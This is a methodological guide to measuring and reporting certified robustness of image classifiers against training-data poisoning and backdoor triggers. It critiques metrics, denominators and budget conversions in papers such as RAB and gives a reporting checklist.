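
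At a budget of 0.5, five images have a large enough radius, but the prediction for one of them, the 9, is wrong, so certified accuracy is 4 out of 10, or 40%. At a budget of 0.25, it is 60%.

An abstention counts as a failure because the user gets no answer. Leaving abstentions out of the denominator would also reward a defence for answering only the easiest inputs. If a defence certifies 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains on 500 inputs, its certified accuracy is 45%, whereas dividing by the 500 answers alone would give 90%.

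RAB's prediction algorithm also abstains when the radius is smaller than the stated attack budget, so it abstains more often as the budget grows. In the example, it would abstain on one image at a budget of zero and on five at a budget of 0.5.

### Certified rate, median radius and benign accuracy

The certified rate counts every certified answer, right or wrong. In the example, it is 50% at a budget of 0.5. The rate alone does not show how many of the certified answers are wrong. For instance, a classifier that always returns "1" has a certified rate of 100% at every budget, however many of its answers are wrong.

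In an appendix on networks trained with differential privacy, Weber and colleagues show how the two figures can differ. The certificates still came from the noise on the training images. In one test on CIFAR, with a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1 in 2% of the training data, the results at a radius of 0.5 were as follows.

| Noise level σ | Certified rate | Certified accuracy | Certified but wrong |
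|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 67.1% | 12.9% |
| 1.0 | 84.8% | 64.5% | 20.3% |

Someone who looked only at the certified rate would choose the higher noise level, although it certified fewer correct answers and many more wrong ones.

The median certified radius is the budget at which certified accuracy drops below 50%. It is 0.41 in the ten-digit example. Levine and Feizi reported this median as the number of insertions and deletions each ensemble could withstand at 50% certified accuracy. The median does not show certified accuracy at other budgets. Two defences could have the same median even if one certifies 90% of images at small budgets and the other only 51%. If accuracy without an attack is already below 50%, there is no useful median.

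Some of the confusion comes from which inputs the median includes. In the example, the median rises from 0.41 to 0.62 if the defender includes only images with a correct certified answer. This version can improve when the defence abstains on difficult images.

Benign accuracy is accuracy on clean inputs, for a model trained on either clean or poisoned data, depending on the paper. Weber and colleagues measured it after training on poisoned data. Benign accuracy does not measure protection, and an undefended model often has the highest value. The defender should state whether the defence could abstain. If the ten digits in the example are clean, benign accuracy is 80% when the most common vote always counts as the answer, and 70% when the defence may abstain.

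Many papers on backdoor defences don't report benign accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of these papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported it, while about 65% and 80% reported the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. A defence can block every attack by making the model useless, and in Abad and colleagues' ImageNet tests some defences reduced benign accuracy almost to zero.

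### Drawing the curve over budgets

A curve of certified accuracy against budget gives more information than any of these figures. To draw it, the defender sorts the correctly classified inputs by radius. The curve starts at the share of inputs with a correct certified answer at a budget of zero, which is 70% in the example, and drops by one input's share at each input's radius.

Every point on a curve should come from the same defence. Testing several noise levels and plotting the best result at each budget produces a curve that no single model can match. Choosing the noise level from the test results is also misleading, because the best level may differ between attacks. In their experiments with differential privacy, Weber and colleagues obtained the following certified accuracies on MNIST with the blended trigger at a radius of 2.0.

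| Trigger size and share of data poisoned | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2% | 67.4% | 96.8% |
| 1.0, 10% | 91.6% | 49.3% |

Some of this difference may be random variation between training runs. Either way, a defender who picks the better column for each attack will overstate how well the defence would work against an unknown attack. It is safer to choose the noise level using separate validation images.

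A flat stretch in the curve can also be a sign of a small number of models. In the ImageNet tests with σ = 1, certified accuracy was the same at radii of 0.05 and 0.1 for all six attacks. This suggests that the ensemble had at most about 50 networks, because with so few, one vote would change the radius by 0.05 or more. RAB's main ImageNette experiments used 200 networks.

Reporting certified accuracy for a budget with several parts takes several curves. Rose and Oprea plot certified accuracy against the percentage of poisoned training examples, with a separate curve for each limit on the change per image. They use R for this percentage, whereas Weber and colleagues use R for the L2 radius, so "certified accuracy at R = 0.5" could mean 0.5% poisoned data or an L2 radius of 0.5.

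### Errors in the certificates and in the sample

Certificates based on a random sample of models can be wrong. With the usual error rate of α = 0.001 per input, a defender who tests 10,000 images should expect at most 10 wrong certificates. That would overstate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average.

Because the same networks vote on every image, one unlucky set of networks could produce many wrong certificates together. The chance of 100 or more wrong certificates is still at most 10%, since a higher chance would push the expected number above 10.

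The defender can make all 10,000 certificates hold at once with probability 99.9% by using an error rate of 0.001/10,000 for each, but this reduces the radius. When 1,000 networks with σ = 0.5 all agree, the radius falls from 1.23 to 1.07, and the largest attack covered, for a trigger of size 0.1, falls from 151 poisoned images to about 115. Voting over separate parts of the data and counting stored neighbours do not need this correction.

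α does not cover the additional uncertainty from using a finite test set. If a defence correctly classifies and certifies 94 of 400 test images, its certified accuracy on that set is 23.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for its certified accuracy on similar images runs from about 19% to 28%. With 10,000 test images, the interval would be less than two percentage points wide.

RAB's nearest-neighbour results for Spambase may come from a much smaller sample. Against the four-pixel and blended triggers, certified accuracy was 33.3% and 41.7%, and empirical accuracy was 50.0% and 58.3%. These percentages match four, five, six and seven twelfths, so Weber and colleagues may have scored only 12 emails for each trigger, although 24 or 36 would give the same percentages. Five correct certificates out of 12 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%.

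### The choice of denominator

Suppose a researcher adds a trigger to 1,000 test images, and the attack succeeds against an undefended model on 400 of them. The defence returns a correct certified answer for 94 of those 400 images and for 560 of the other 600.

| Images scored | Correct and certified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 successful attacks | 94 | 23.5% |
| All 1,000 triggered images | 654 | 65.4% |

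Both figures describe the same defence and the same votes. The lower one measures how well the defence protects images that the attack would otherwise have affected, while the higher one also includes images that the attack was unlikely to affect.

If s is the attack success rate, the two are related by

accuracy on all images = s · (accuracy on successful attacks) + (1 − s) · (accuracy on the rest).

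A weak attack therefore raises the overall figure. With the two group accuracies unchanged, the overall figure would be 92.6% if the attack succeeded on 1% of images and 30.5% if it succeeded on 90%.

RAB's main results and its appendix appear to use different denominators. The table compares the results on MNIST for a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1.

| | Main results | With differential privacy |
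|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.5 | 1.0 or 2.0 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 92.6% | 99.7% or 99.4% |
| Attack success without the defence | Not given | 0.2% |
| Images scored | Successful attacks only | Apparently all triggered images |
| Certified accuracy | 23.5% | 99.8% at radius 0.2 |

The rise in certified accuracy from 23.5% to 99.8% is not good evidence that differential privacy helped. The attack in the appendix failed on almost every image, so nearly all the images counted there were ones that an undefended model also classified safely. The main results count only images on which the attack succeeded, which were about 0.2% of those in the appendix. Another 0.2% lacked a correct certificate, and the published figures do not show whether these were the same images. Certified accuracy calculated as in the main results could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%.

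The tasks probably differ as well, since the higher clean accuracy suggests two classes instead of ten. The noise levels are also different. A fair test of differential privacy would change only the training algorithm. An early version of the paper described the private models as more robust and the published version does not, but readers cannot check either conclusion by comparing the two tables.

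One CIFAR attack in the appendix is more informative. Without a defence, a one-pixel trigger of size 1.0 in 10% of the training data succeeded on 95.7% of images. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2 was 53.8%. Since the undefended attack failed on only 4.3% of images, certified accuracy on the images where it succeeded must have been between 52% and 56%, provided the 95.7% and 53.8% refer to the same images.

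However, those certificates do not cover the attack. They prove only that changing the training set by less than the radius of 0.2 would not have altered the answers, and a single poisoned image changes it by 1.0. The trigger may therefore have altered the answers.

Scoring only successful attacks also requires a definition of success. In RAB's main CIFAR-10 experiments, the undefended network misclassified about 40% of clean images. If every wrong answer on a triggered image counts as a successful attack, many of the selected images may be ones the network would have misclassified without the trigger. A better rule is to count an attack as successful only if the undefended model classifies the clean image correctly and predicts the attacker's class once the trigger is added.

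Images that already belong to the attacker's target class should also be left out, because an attack that makes the model label every image "1" cannot cause an error on a real 1. With ten equally common classes, keeping those images would give even a completely compromised model an accuracy of 10%.

The whole clean test set is the best denominator for a general claim, because it does not depend on the strength of an attack or the choice of undefended model. Results on successful attacks are also useful if the researcher states how many attacks succeeded.

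### When empirical accuracy is an upper bound

A certified correct answer stays correct under every attack within the certified budget. Empirical robust accuracy therefore cannot be lower than certified accuracy, provided both are measured for the same model on the same inputs and the attack stays within that budget.

Only RAB's own empirical accuracy is an upper bound on its certified accuracy. Weber and colleagues write that the empirical accuracy of other defences is also an upper bound, but their own results contradict this. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, RAB's certified accuracy was 23.5% and its empirical accuracy was 41.2%, while the sphere filter's empirical accuracy was 3.1%.

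Measuring certified and empirical accuracy on different inputs causes the same problem. In the invented case, the defence has a certified accuracy of 65.4% on all the triggered images. If its empirical accuracy is 40% on the 400 successful attacks, the certified accuracy appears to exceed the upper bound set by the empirical accuracy, although both figures are correct.

RAB computes certified and empirical accuracy from the same votes, on triggered images and with networks trained on poisoned data. Certified accuracy counts only some of the correct answers, so it can never exceed empirical accuracy, however large the attack. Certified accuracy can therefore be lower than empirical accuracy even when the certificates do not cover the attack.

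Using votes from poisoned training data also makes the certified figure depend on the attack. Suppose two attacks use the same labels and test image but add different patterns to the training images, each with a combined L2 size of 0.1. The two poisoned training sets can be up to 0.2 apart, so if the defender counts votes under one attack, the certified radius must exceed 0.2 to guarantee the same answer under the other. A radius greater than 0.1 covers both attacks if the defender counts votes on the clean training set.

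Researchers who want a certified accuracy that holds for every attack of a given size should compute the certificates from clean data, although someone who has deployed a defence has only the data they received, which may already be poisoned.

### Converting budgets between methods

The safe way to compare budgets is to start with an attack, find its largest possible size in the certificate's unit, and check whether the certificate covers that size. For example, an attacker might change four pixels from black to white in each of 60 MNIST training images without changing the labels.

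| Unit | Size of the attack |
|---|---|
| Changed training examples | 60 |
| Insertions and deletions | 120 |
| Share of the full MNIST training set | 0.1% |
| Share of MNIST-17 | 0.46% |
| Share of a 60-image sample | 100% |
| Pixels changed per image (L0) | 4 |
| L2 size per image | 2 |
| L2 size over the whole training set | 15.5 |

If the defender does not know the exact attack, the conversion must use the worst attack allowed. The next table gives the largest combined L2 size for m images with d pixels each and brightness between 0 and 1.

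| Limit on each changed image | Largest combined L2 size |
|---|---|
| L2 size of ε | ε√m |
| L1 size of ε | ε√m |
| L-infinity size of ε | ε√(dm) |
| At most s changed pixels | √(sm) |
| No limit | √(dm) |

In the example, a limit of four changed pixels gives an exact bound of √(4 × 60) = 15.5. If the defender knew only that each pixel could change by at most 1, the formula would give √(784 × 60) = 217. That bound is still valid, but it makes the attack look 14 times as large.

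Rose and Oprea used the formulas for L1, L2 and L-infinity limits to compare their method with RAB. In one experiment, they chose limits in the three norms that convert to the same L2 size. On MNIST, for instance, an L2 limit of 1 corresponds to an L1 limit of 1 or an L-infinity limit of 1/28. Gaussian noise then gives the same certificate in all three cases, which makes it easier to see where other kinds of noise do better or worse.

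Some certificates cannot cover another kind of attack, whatever conversion the defender uses.

| What the certificate limits | Attack outside the certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Combined L2 size, at RAB's usual radii | Replacing even one image freely | One MNIST image can change by 28, but the radius in RAB's main MNIST experiments could not exceed 1.23 |
| Number of changed pixels per image | A small L1, L2 or L-infinity change | The attacker can alter every pixel slightly |
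| Changes to images | False labels | The proof keeps the labels fixed |
| Changes to the training set | A trigger's own effect on the test image | Both predictions use the same test image |
| Replacements | Insertions or deletions | The proof keeps the size of the training set fixed |

Two methods can still certify against the same attacker even if their radii have no common unit. For example, RAB and bagging can both certify against an attacker who changes six training images by at most 0.1 each and leaves the labels and test image alone. RAB needs a radius greater than 0.1 × √6 ≈ 0.245, and bagging needs a certificate for six replacements. The comparison is fair for that attacker, although bagging also protects against much larger changes to the same six images.

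Readers can convert a percentage to a number of training examples only if the researcher gives the size of the training set and says whether that means the full dataset or the sample used for fine-tuning.

### What to report

Abad and colleagues found that researchers use inconsistent names for the same measures and often introduce new ones without explanation. A reader can interpret a certified figure under any name if the researcher provides the following details:

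- the two predictions that the certificate proves equal, and whether the votes came from clean or poisoned training data
- the number of training examples that may change, the size of the training set, and whether the attacker may insert or delete examples
- the largest change to each image and to the test input, with the norm and the scale of the features, and whether labels may change
- the number of test inputs, how the researcher chose them, and whether they carried a trigger
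- the shares of certified correct answers, certified wrong answers and abstentions, which should add up to 100%
- the number of classes and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer
- the accuracy of the defended and undefended models when there is no attack
- the number of models, the error rate α, and whether α applies to each input or to the whole test set
- how the researcher chose the noise level and other settings, and how much the results varied between training runs
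- any pretrained weights, feature extractors or clean data that the defence has to trust
- the running time with and without the defence on the same hardware, as Abad and colleagues recommend

A complete statement can be short, as in this example: "Of 10,000 clean MNIST test images, the defence certified a correct answer for 4,100, certified a wrong answer for 200 and abstained on 5,700. The certificates cover L2 changes of up to 0.1 to the test image and to each of 60 training images, out of 60,000. They do not cover false labels, insertions or deletions. The probability that all the certificates hold simultaneously is at least 99.9%." A reader can calculate from these counts that the certified accuracy is 41% and the certified rate is 43%.

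The published experiments contain several faults that a reviewer should look for.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The budget is incomplete | RAB's main results omit the number of poisoned images |
| The certified radius is smaller than the attack tested | RAB with differential privacy on CIFAR, with a trigger of size 1.0 |
| The attack rarely works without a defence | The one-pixel attack on MNIST that succeeded on 0.2% of images |
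| The certified figure is no better than a constant answer | RAB's 9.2% on ten-class ImageNette |
| The researcher chose a setting using the attack results | The patch-verifier threshold in PECAN's BadNets tests |
| One method has joint certificates and the other has individual ones | Nearest neighbours against bagging on MNIST |
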